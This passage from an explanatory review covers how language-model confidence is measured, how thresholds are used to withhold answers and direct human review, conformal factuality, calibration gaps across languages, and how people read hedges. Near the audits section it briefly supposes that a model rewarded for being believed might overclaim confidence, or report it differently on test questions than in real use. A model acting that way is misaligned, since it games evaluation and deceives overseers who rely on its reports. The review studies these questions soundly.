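1. A language model splits the answer into claims that can be checked separately. "Tycho Brahe, born in 1546, lost part of his nose in a duel and died in 1604" contains three.
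2. Each claim gets a confidence score.
3. A person or another model marks each claim right or wrong against a reference.
4. The researchers calculate AUROC from pairs of right and wrong claims.

The score can come from several sources. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to write its answer as separate claims, each with a stated confidence. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) adapts methods made for short answers by generating questions about each claim and averaging the resulting scores. In a third method, sampling agreement, the system writes more biographies and checks how many support each claim. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found that sampling agreement generally worked best, and that the best scores for whole sentences had much lower AUROCs than the best scores for claims. Sentences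 in that study contained about five claims each, so one score often covered both right and wrong claims.

Such scores can help a system highlight or delete doubtful claims. But pooling claims about famous and obscure subjects can exaggerate how well the scores work, as can pooling easy and hard questions. Few studies separately report AUROC within answers. For example, *IUQ* (2026) gives one figure per model and method on each of two benchmarks of long factual answers.

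In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) calculated both for more than 50 models. Their six main tasks include multiplying matrices, translating DNA sequences and predicting the output of computer code. Each task has only one correct answer, so a program can mark a model's response item by item without the errors of a human or AI judge.

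Within an answer, many models ranked single items, such as one number in a matrix, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, so some were no better than chance. Across all answers pooled together, confidence ranked whole lines, such as matrix rows, significantly better than single items. This seems to contradict the finding that sentences are harder to rank than claims. The results may differ because a matrix row combines token probabilities from several similar items, which reduces noise, while a sentence of prose mixes different facts.

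The program's marking may make the ranking within answers look worse than it is, because it compares items by position. If a model leaves one word out of a list, every later word counts as wrong, even if it belongs in the list. The model may have good reason to be confident in those words. When Amit and colleagues aligned the answers before marking them, accuracy rose, especially on the logic task.

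An item's position can also make a ranking look better. The models made more errors towards the end of an answer, and once 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. Any score that declined along the answer would therefore rank many right items above wrong ones, even if it did not reflect the model's knowledge of each item.

Reasoning made the models more accurate on these tasks but worse at ranking items by confidence. The size of the loss is unclear, since Amit and colleagues report a 23% drop in AUROC in the main text but a median drop of about 5% for reasoning models in an appendix. Podolak and Verma, by contrast, found that stated confidence ranked answers better after reasoning. The results may differ because Amit and colleagues relied mainly on token probabilities in the final answer, and a model that has already worked out a number in its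 reasoning may copy it with near certainty, whether or not it is right.

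## Using the ranking to withhold answers and direct human review

A reviewer with time to check a fifth of a chatbot's answers needs only a ranking of the answers by confidence to find the least certain fifth. Other decisions also need a mapping from confidence to accuracy, fitted on answers that have been marked right or wrong.

In the ten-answer example, the answers from most to least confident were right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. Accepting only the top five raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. A reviewer who instead keeps all ten and checks the bottom four finds three of the four errors, while checking four at random would find 1.6 on average. These figures are the same for the high scores (0.90 to 0.99) and the spread scores (0.05 to 0.95) because they depend only on the order of the answers.

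The fourth error, ranked fourth, matters most because the reviewer doesn't check it. Suppose the same pattern repeats over 100 batches. The reviewer makes 400 checks and finds 300 errors, which makes the ranking look excellent, but the 600 unchecked answers contain another 100 errors. The reviewer's records would be the same whether those 600 answers contained no errors or 200. If the reviewer also checked one of the top six answers at random in each batch, they would have an 89% chance of finding at least one of the missed errors within 12 batches.

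### Decisions that need a level

Suppose a check costs $2 and an undetected error costs $20. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, leaving it unchecked costs 20(1 − *p*) dollars on average, so a check pays for itself when *p* is below 90%. In general, with a cost *k* per check and *L* per error, it pays to check when

$$p<1-\frac{k}{L}$$

This is a form of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. A reviewer who applied the rule to the high scores would check nothing, since none is below 0.90, and the four errors would cost $80. With the spread scores, the reviewer would check nine answers for $18. The cheapest policy in hindsight is to check the bottom seven for $14. The reviewer could find those seven using either set of scores, but could not tell from the scores to stop at seven.

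Meeting a target such as "no more than 5% errors among the answers we release" requires the same mapping to accuracy. Choosing between two models also requires it, because one may sound surer than the other without being more accurate.

The right overall level of confidence isn't much use either if the model ranks questions poorly. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question or pass it to a stronger model. After fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve in at least one of five attempts. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, so it would have made fewer wrong decisions by choosing to solve every question. A version trained by reinforcement learning made the right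 decision 87.8% of the time.

### Choosing a threshold from marked answers

A confidence threshold that only just meets an error target on one sample of marked answers is about as likely to miss the target as to meet it on the next sample. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this method in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, with a 5% target for three commercial systems in 51 languages. On new requests, the error rate exceeded 5% about half the time.

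Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, add a safety margin:

1. Mark a sample of the model's answers and record the confidence of each.
2. List K possible thresholds before looking at the results.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted answers, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
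5. Use the threshold that accepts the most answers while its bound stays within the target. If no threshold qualifies, report that the target is out of reach.

The simpler of their two bounds comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

$$\text{upper bound}=\frac{k}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

Here γ is the tolerated chance that the bound is too low. With 10 errors in 200 accepted answers and γ at 5%, the bound is 5% + 8.7% = 13.7%. The Clopper-Pearson bound is tighter, at 8.3%. It is the error rate at which a sample of 200 would have only a 5% chance of containing 10 or fewer errors. With a target of 10%, this threshold passes under the Clopper-Pearson bound but not under the first bound.

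Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so the proof divides the total chance of failure, δ, by the number of thresholds, K. With 50 thresholds and δ at 5%, γ drops to 0.1% and the Clopper-Pearson bound rises to about 11.6%, which misses the target. Dong and Shinnou skip this correction in their experiments. They justify this by citing fixed-sequence testing, which tries thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their printed algorithm continues after failures and keeps the last threshold that passes, a procedure their theorem doesn't cover.

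Small samples can't certify a low error rate. The top three of the ten answers are all correct, but the upper bound on their error rate is still 63%. Even with no errors, certifying an error rate of at most 10% at γ = 5% takes 29 accepted answers. Certifying at most 5% takes 59, and at most 1% takes 299.

Dong and Shinnou tested the method on multiple-choice questions about common sense, using semantic entropy over ten sampled answers as the confidence signal. They repeated it on 100 random splits of the data. These are results for five of their seven models, all of them well behind today's best, with the Clopper-Pearson bound:

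| Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Accepted at a 5% target | Accepted at a 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 86.5% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18.2% | 65.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 57.2% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 13.2% |

For the first four models, the average error rate among accepted answers was 4.1% to 4.4% at the 5% target. For Vicuna-13B, only 14 of the 100 splits produced a threshold, and the average error rate in those was 5.5%, above the target. The theorem allows this because it counts "no threshold" as a success. It limits bad thresholds to 5% of all attempts, so when few attempts produce a threshold, bad ones can make up a large share of those that do.

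The guarantee holds even if the scores aren't calibrated, and a poor ranking only reduces the number of answers accepted. But the guarantee covers the error rate of the accepted answers as a group, not any single answer or subject. It also assumes that new questions come from the same source as the marked ones and are answered by the same model with the same prompt.

### When the questions or the prompt change

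Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, broke these assumptions one at a time. They set thresholds with a 10% error target for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Even with nothing changed, the error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials, more than the 5% the method nominally allows. They attribute this to the small number of marked answers. Chance variation in the test sets and trying 100 thresholds without a correction probably contributed too.

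They then set the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and in 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced both figures to zero. The researchers had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect, so they repeated the test with difficulty ratings from another model. The error rate still exceeded 10% in 31% and 36% of trials with the single threshold, and in 2% with separate thresholds.

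Keeping every group within the target at once means answering fewer questions. With Qwen3-4B, a stricter version of the method designed to do this answered 47.8% of questions, compared with 84.9% for a single threshold.

A threshold can fail as badly on a new prompt as on new questions. Formal wording made little difference, but when the prompt asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, 20.3% of the answers that passed the old threshold were wrong. Refitting the threshold on answers to the new prompt cut this error rate to 6.7%, but it also cut the share of questions answered from 67.4% to 36.0%.

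Refitting for a new subject takes a modest number of marked answers. With 25 from ARC-Challenge, the researchers couldn't certify any threshold for Llama. With 100, they could accept 55.9% of answers, and with 500, 70.4%.

Random marking mistakes made the thresholds stricter, not less safe. Flipping 10% of the marks cut the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered from 84.9% to 8.5%, because most confident answers are right and flipping their marks makes them look wrong. A marker who regularly accepts plausible but false answers would make the thresholds looser and less safe, and the guarantee would still appear to hold.

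### What a second look adds

How many errors a threshold removes depends on the confidence measure used. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested self-verification, in which a model sees its own answer and gives the probability that it is true. Qwen2.5-7B got 39.8% of ARC-Challenge questions wrong. Withholding the fifth of its answers with the lowest average token probability left an error rate of 36.9% among the remaining answers. Withholding the fifth with the lowest self-verification scores left 27.1%. The lowest possible rate was 24.8%, which would require every withheld answer to be wrong.

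On TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions, self-verification lowered the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5% at the same coverage, while a perfect ranking would have lowered it to 33.9%. For TinyLlama, a much smaller model, the AUROC of self-verification on these questions was 0.363, so its least confident answers were more likely to be right than its most confident ones. Phalod suggests that a model may detect fragile reasoning more easily than a fluent falsehood.

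The second query often isn't worth the extra computation. Summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, without averaging over length, needs only the original query. At 80% coverage, this gave Qwen2.5-7B error rates of 23.5% on ARC-Challenge and 37.5% on TruthfulQA, both lower than with self-verification. Even a perfect ranking of the original answers couldn't have brought the ARC-Challenge error rate down to 23.5%, so ranking can't explain the whole gain. The summed score also selects different answers, and more of them must be correct.

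### Thresholds compared with models trained to abstain

Zhang and colleagues separate these two sources of improvement in their comparison of thresholds with models that learn to say "I don't know". At coverage *c*, the error rate among accepted answers is

$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here *r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong, and G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number accepted. In the ten-answer example, *r*₀ is 0.4, and accepting five answers gives *c* = 0.5. Three of the five withheld answers are wrong, so G_dis is 0.6. G_ans is 0, so the error rate among accepted answers is 0.8 − 0 − 0.6 = 0.2.

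TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, an average of 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on average token probability and 84.6% for one on semantic entropy. TruthRL still had a lower error rate than the semantic entropy threshold because it had also learned to answer better.

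The researchers therefore trained models only to answer correctly, then applied a threshold to a confidence signal from a probe of the model's activations. The table gives average error rates at each abstention method's coverage. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model on examples of when to abstain, and UCPO is another reinforcement learning method.

| Method | Model trained to abstain | Threshold on the original model | Threshold after training for accuracy |
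|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The threshold did about as well as TruthRL. Its average advantage over three versions of TruthRL was 1.5 points, but all of that came from Qwen3-8B. The threshold did slightly worse on the other two models.

The stronger argument for thresholds is that they make coverage easier to control. An engineer can move a threshold at any time, whereas changing TruthRL's reward for abstention requires retraining. Raising that reward from −0.5 to 0.5 also moved coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. But a threshold needs a confidence signal fitted to the current model. Training for accuracy often weakened token probability and semantic entropy as signals, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, while a probe refitted after training kept most of its AUROC.

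### Deleting doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method that deletes the least certain claims from an answer, so a biography with one doubtful date can be given without that date. The method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a cut-off that works for a chosen share of new cases.

1. Researchers split *n* sample answers into claims, then score and mark each claim, as when they measure ranking within an answer.
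2. For each answer, the method finds the lowest threshold above which every claim is right. Suppose the claims about Tycho Brahe score 0.9 for his birth in 1546, 0.8 for the duel and 0.6 for the wrong year of death. The safe threshold is 0.6.
3. It sorts the *n* safe thresholds from low to high and takes the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the tolerated share of answers with any error and the brackets mean rounding up.
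4. In each new answer, it deletes every claim that doesn't score above this threshold.

With 99 sample answers and α at 10%, the method uses the 90th-lowest safe threshold. A new answer also has a safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the new answer comes from the same source as the samples, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places among the other 99. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is no higher than the threshold the method uses, in which case every remaining claim is right.

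This argument works for any scores, so if scores rank the claims within an answer only weakly, as some studies found, more claims would be deleted but accuracy would not fall. However, the 90% is an average over possible samples, and an unlucky sample can give a worse threshold. Dong and Shinnou's bound is designed to allow for this.

Applied to GPT-4, the method kept most claims and raised the share of answers with no false claims from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for search questions and from 75% to 95% for mathematics.

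An answer with no claims left also counts as correct, which makes the method look better than it is. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that high targets often produced empty or uninformative answers. They propose also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim and how many still contain enough to answer the question. The guarantee also failed when the questions changed or when the researchers added distracting material. Small models that test whether a reference text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

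Deleting claims causes a further problem in reasoning, where one step depends on another. If the method deletes the second line of a proof, the third may be true but no longer follow from the lines that remain. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) uses a graph of which claims depend on which, and keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims that support it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice.

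Other successors are meant to make the guarantee less of an average over all prompts. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Cherian and colleagues that extends the guarantee to separate groups of prompts, because a guarantee over all topics may fail on one of them. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) still guarantees only the overall rate. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets targets of 90% and 95% for questions that draw on several documents, but uses only 60 questions. With so few, the 95% threshold is always one of the three highest safe thresholds in the sample, so one or two unusual answers can change it a lot.

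### One threshold in many languages

A confidence threshold can keep errors low in every language and still give some users much less service. Yao and colleagues sent 1,000 voice assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial interfaces. Each interface chooses from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for every option. The system handled a request automatically if the top option had a probability of at least 0.9, and otherwise passed it to a person.

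| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled automatically, English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Handled automatically, Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Handled automatically, Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Errors among handled requests, English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Errors among handled requests, worst language | 8.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |

Lower accuracy explains only part of this. When someone asked for the time, gpt-6-luna chose the right option in all three languages, but with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. Among requests that a system got right both in English and in another language, it handled the English version 8.6 to 11.7 points more often on average. For gpt-6-luna, expected calibration error (ECE) did not reveal this gap. It differed from the English figure by at most 1.8 points in any language, while coverage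 differed by up to 32 points.

Setting a separate threshold for each language doesn't solve the problem. With every language held to a 5% error rate, the systems still handled 17 to 19 percentage points more of the English requests than of those in the average other language. Translating each request into English first reduced the gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points at the 0.9 threshold, but only to between 7 and 14 points at a common 5% error rate. The requests were originally written in English, which might have favoured it. However, the gap was even larger, at 25 to 33 points, for requests that speakers of 16 African languages wrote themselves and people then translated into English.

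*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, November 2026) tested seven open-weight models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. Token probability separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where accuracy was half as high. By answering only the African-language questions on which it was most confident, a model could answer an average of 7.6% of them without exceeding its English error rate. This figure is optimistic because the best threshold was chosen in hindsight. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 50.8%.

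Recalibration lowered ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of answerable questions stayed the same because the order of the answers by confidence didn't change. It isn't clear that the languages themselves make the models' confidence worse. Confidence ranked answers about equally badly on the hardest English questions, where accuracy was as low as in the African languages. When Grimbly compared questions of equal difficulty in English, most of the gap remained, but the African versions were still harder for the models. Whatever the cause, speakers of these languages would wait for a person far more often or receive many more wrong answers.

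### Audits and refitting

A team that reviews only low-ranked answers can't find errors in the high-ranked ones. To detect those errors, it can also check a random sample of the answers that the system releases. Suppose the team can check 200 of 1,000 answers a week. It checks the 160 least confident and a random 40 of the other 840. If two of the 40 are wrong, then about 42 of the 840 are wrong. The sample is small, so by the Clopper-Pearson bound the true number could be as high as 125. Pooling several weeks of samples narrows this range, provided nothing important has changed between them.

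Audits also supply the marked answers needed to set the next threshold. If the team has marked only low-ranked answers, it can't tell how accurate the high-ranked ones are. It should sample each language and major subject separately, because errors in a small group barely affect the overall error rate. The old threshold has no guarantee once the model, prompt or type of question changes. Salem and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred newly marked answers are usually enough to set a new one.

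None of these studies tests whether stated confidence stays reliable when a model is rewarded for being believed. Yang and colleagues rewarded their models for correct decisions about what they could solve, and TruthRL penalises wrong answers, so a model loses points for overclaiming in both cases. Rewarding a model for every answer that passed the threshold would instead encourage overclaiming. If confidence then rose equally for all answers, refitting the threshold would correct it. If it rose mostly for wrong answers that would otherwise be withheld, the ranking itself would get worse. A model might also report its confidence differently on marked test questions than in real use, so a threshold fitted to the test questions would be wrong from the start. Until someone runs such experiments, the safest check is a random audit of answers from real use, marked by people or programs that don't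 rely on the model's stated confidence.

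## How people read hedges

A program can sort answers by confidence score without interpreting the scores, but someone who reads "it was probably 1648" has to decide how much to trust it. Psychologists have studied how people understand words like "probably" since the 1960s, mostly using forecasts and medical risks. People broadly agree on how to rank these words by strength, but they assign very different probabilities to them.

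### Agreement on order, disagreement on numbers

A probability word covers a range of probabilities with no sharp boundaries. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) describes this range with a membership function, which assigns each probability a value from 0, where the word doesn't fit at all, to 1, where it definitely fits. For one person, "likely" might have a value of 0 at a probability of 40%, 0.5 at 60% and 1 at 75%, then fall near 95%, where the person would say "almost certain" instead. Another person's function may peak elsewhere, so two people can each use the word consistently and still misunderstand each other.

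Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, combined 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 in which people translated such words into percentages. For the 35 expressions that appeared in at least four studies, the averages run from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", in fairly even steps. The largest gap is between "perhaps" at 50% and "reasonably possible" at 62%. (An average can reach 0% only if everyone answers 0%, which partly explains the 7% for "impossible".)

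The 35 expressions are spread over 88 points, so neighbours are on average only 2.6 points apart. The four standard errors that Vogel and colleagues give in their text are about as large, at 2.0 to 3.6 points. The averages are therefore enough to rank "perhaps" against "definite", but often not to rank two neighbours. Some expressions may not differ in meaning. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) compared 18 expressions in three ways and found that "probable" and "likely" meant the same.

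Estimates vary widely around these averages. Vogel and colleagues cite estimates for "likely" that range from 50% to 95%. For 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. The order of the expressions seems more stable. In one study they describe, British, Greek and Malaysian participants put 23 expressions in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers. This comparison uses group averages, so individuals within each group may still have ordered the expressions differently.

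Readers can disagree about what probability a hedge conveys without harm if they only need to rank answers. Suppose a sceptical reader takes "likely" to mean 60% and "possible" to mean 35%, while a trusting reader takes them to mean 85% and 50%. Both would check the "possible" answer first. But if both check every answer they think is less than 75% likely to be correct, the sceptical reader checks both answers and the trusting reader checks only the "possible" one.

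Giving a phrase an official definition doesn't easily get people to read it as the same number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for probabilities over 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how 25 groups of people in 24 countries read such phrases, in 17 languages. According to Fordham University, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. More readings matched the IPCC's definitions when the numbers were printed beside the words, and for the most extreme words the share that matched doubled. A chatbot could also write "very likely (over 90%)", but that would only help if its percentages were reliable.

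### How the topic changes the meaning

People also interpret a hedge using what they already know. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, students read matched forecasts about events that differed only in their base rate, or how common they were. In a separate experiment, professional weather forecasters judged statements about medical situations. People took words such as "possible" and "usually" to mean a higher probability when the event was more common.

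Base rates can reverse the order of two hedges. Suppose a reader interprets a hedge as the midpoint between its usual meaning and the event's base rate. "Possible", which usually means 50% to this reader, becomes 70% for something that happens 90% of the time. "Likely", which usually means 70%, becomes 40% for something that happens 10% of the time.

Whether this adjustment helps depends on how the writer chose the hedge. If a model's hedge already reflects the base rate, a reader who adjusts for the base rate counts it twice. But Liu and Cohan found that the same hedge tends to stand for higher confidence on easier questions. With such a model, a reader is right to trust "probably" more in an answer about a capital city than in one about an astronomer's death.

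### What readers can tell from a model's explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how people read text from language models. Their two main experiments included 301 native English speakers in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right without seeing the model's own confidence scores.

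GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence by the token probability of the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model to check its answer and used the token probability of the word "true".

In the first experiment, with 122 participants, the prompt gave the model its own answer and asked for an explanation, without mentioning uncertainty. Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the information in the token probabilities did not reach them. The AUROC formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties. People often repeat round numbers, so applying the formula literally would understate their ability. But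 the researchers say they used the Mann-Whitney approach, which normally counts a tie as half.

Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable did little better. With GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right had an AUROC of 0.600 on that topic, compared with 0.579 for the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also trusted the models too much. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions spread evenly over the range of token probabilities, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-3.5 got 63% of all the MMLU questions right but only 55% of those in the study. For trivia, the drop was from 85% to 63%. Someone who knew roughly how often a model is usually right would therefore have looked overconfident here. People could also barely tell the right answers from the wrong ones, which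 the choice of questions doesn't explain.

### The effects of hedges and length

For the second experiment, with 179 other participants, the researchers had the models write nine versions of each response. Each version said "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the token probability, and each wording came in three lengths. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions contained only the hedge and the answer.

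For all three models, people trusted "sure" more than "somewhat sure", and "somewhat sure" more than "not sure". The Bayes factor was above 100 for each comparison, which means the data were over 100 times more probable if the wording had an effect than if it had none.

The hedge may not have caused the whole effect, because the instruction to sound unsure could also have changed the reasoning. For example, GPT-3.5's short "not sure" explanation for a physics question about two colliding carts cast doubt on option A, which was right, and then gave D as the correct answer.

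Readers agreed only moderately on how much to trust the nine versions. The average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.55 for each of the multiple-choice models and 0.34 for GPT-4o. But each person rated each version only four or five times, on different questions, so the correlations would have been well below 1 even if everyone had read the hedges the same way.

Longer explanations raised trust without helping people spot errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses with only a hedge, and the data slightly favoured no difference between them. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the hedges without regard to token probability, so following the hedges helped little. If a model writes more about some answers than others, length can therefore distort how readers rank their reliability. A wrong answer with three paragraphs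 of explanation may seem more reliable than a correct one-line answer.

### Matching the words to token probability

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the hedge followed the token probability. They didn't show anyone a new set of responses. Instead, they selected from the ratings they already had:

1. Choose two cut-offs, such as 0.65 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5.
2. Assign "not sure" to answers with a token probability up to the lower cut-off, "somewhat sure" to those between the two, and "sure" to those above the higher one.
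3. Keep a rating only if the participant happened to see the assigned wording.

About a third of the ratings should remain, since each question appeared about equally often with each hedge. The table compares these remaining ratings with those of the default explanations.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC: token probability | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC: readers, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
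| AUROC: readers, matched hedges | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| ECE: token probability | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE: readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE: readers, matched hedges | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

Matching closed 65% of the gap in AUROC for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, readers were then better calibrated than the token probabilities, which were somewhat too low.

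These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. When averaged over all possible cut-offs, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, so 57% of the improvement remained. A further experiment with 81 people supports the general result. The models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and the same kind of selection gave AUROCs of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2.

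A real system with matched hedges could do better than the simulation, because the participants saw hedges unrelated to token probability and so could not learn that "not sure" was a useful warning. It could also do worse, because each participant saw all three hedges across 40 answers, while someone who asks a single question has nothing to compare the wording with.

Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers, and matching the hedges to the model's confidence did not make these more accurate. Participants followed the model in 82% of cases and were right about as often as the model was (51% against 52% for GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% for PaLM 2). When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them didn't know the subjects well enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better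 one. Someone at home could look the answer up, and could use well-placed hedges to decide when to do so.

All three models are now old, but the effects of "not sure" and of length are findings about readers, and there is no obvious reason they would disappear with newer models. The AUROC of about 0.6 for default explanations, however, depends on how these particular models wrote. A model that hedges well gives readers more information about which answers to trust. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Claude Sonnet 4's hedges ranked its answers well once it was prompted to hedge. But a program scored those hedges, and people might learn less from them.

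### First-person and impersonal hedges

Every response in the second experiment opened with a first-person hedge, though some explanations added impersonal ones later. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared first-person hedges directly with impersonal ones like "It's not clear, but...". They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with it. People's own answers also became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers.

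Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that the two kinds of hedge differ, because a slightly smaller effect can miss significance by chance. But a developer who replaces "I'm not sure" with "it's not clear", perhaps to make a chatbot sound less human, can't assume that readers will be as careful with the new wording.

### Whether models read hedges as people do

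Researchers often use a language model to score hedges in place of human readers, whose ratings are slow and expensive to collect. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, the typical gap between a model's score and the average human rating was about 14 points on a 100-point scale for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, 17 for GPT-5 nano and 19 for GPT-4o mini. With a different prompt, the gap for GPT-5 rose to 17 points.

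The human averages in that comparison come from unusually similar ratings, because the researchers discarded about three quarters of the original ratings for being too far from the average. The same rule would have removed only about a third if everyone had rated sentences as the most reliable participants did. Some of the people they screened out were clearly careless, such as those who gave a confidence of 100 to a refusal to answer, but others may have understood the hedges differently.

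Models may agree with people better on the order of hedges than on the numbers they assign to them. Eikema and colleagues rated the wording of 100 answers by hand, following the averages from Vogel and colleagues, and found a rank correlation of 0.92 between their ratings and GPT-5's. This was an easy test, since the answers came from a model trained to use nine standard phrases.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* cites a 2024 study by Belém and colleagues which found that a model's reading of a hedge can also depend on its prior beliefs. Base rates have a similar effect on people's readings, but when a model is used to score hedges, the effect can mislead researchers. Suppose the scoring model has learned that Tycho Brahe died in 1601. It may then give "probably 1604" a lower score than "probably 1601". The scores would separate the right answer from the wrong one,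 although both answers have the same hedge and a person couldn't use it to decide which to check.

### Perceived confidence in seven languages

Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages how confident a model sounded. GPT-5 mini wrote answers with hedges of four strengths, and the researchers selected 80 per language. For each answer, ten people per language gave the lowest and highest chance of being right that the model seemed to assign to it. Steyvers and colleagues instead asked people to judge whether the answer was actually right.

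| Language | People kept | Average range | Average width | Sentences with split ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 38.7–61.3% | 22.6 points | 13.75% |
| French | 10 | 37.2–62.5% | 25.3 points | 5% |
| German | 10 | 36.5–60.8% | 24.3 points | 3.75% |
| Italian | 10 | 47.2–68.8% | 21.6 points | 13.75% |
| Chinese | 8 | 41.3–65.6% | 24.3 points | 1.25% |
| Japanese | 9 | 34.3–59.9% | 25.7 points | 25% |
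| Hindi | 7 | 39.0–68.0% | 29.0 points | 12.5% |

Even a single reader typically took a hedge to cover 22 to 29 points, which fits a membership function better than a fixed number. In the last column, "split" means that people's ranges for a sentence formed two blocks with a gap between them.

Languages differed most in how people read the weakest and strongest hedges. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the weakest hedges as more confident than speakers of the other five languages did, and Japanese speakers rated the strongest hedges as less confident. But English and German speakers rated the next-weakest hedges higher than Italian and Hindi speakers did, so a developer couldn't correct for these differences by adding a fixed number of points for each language.

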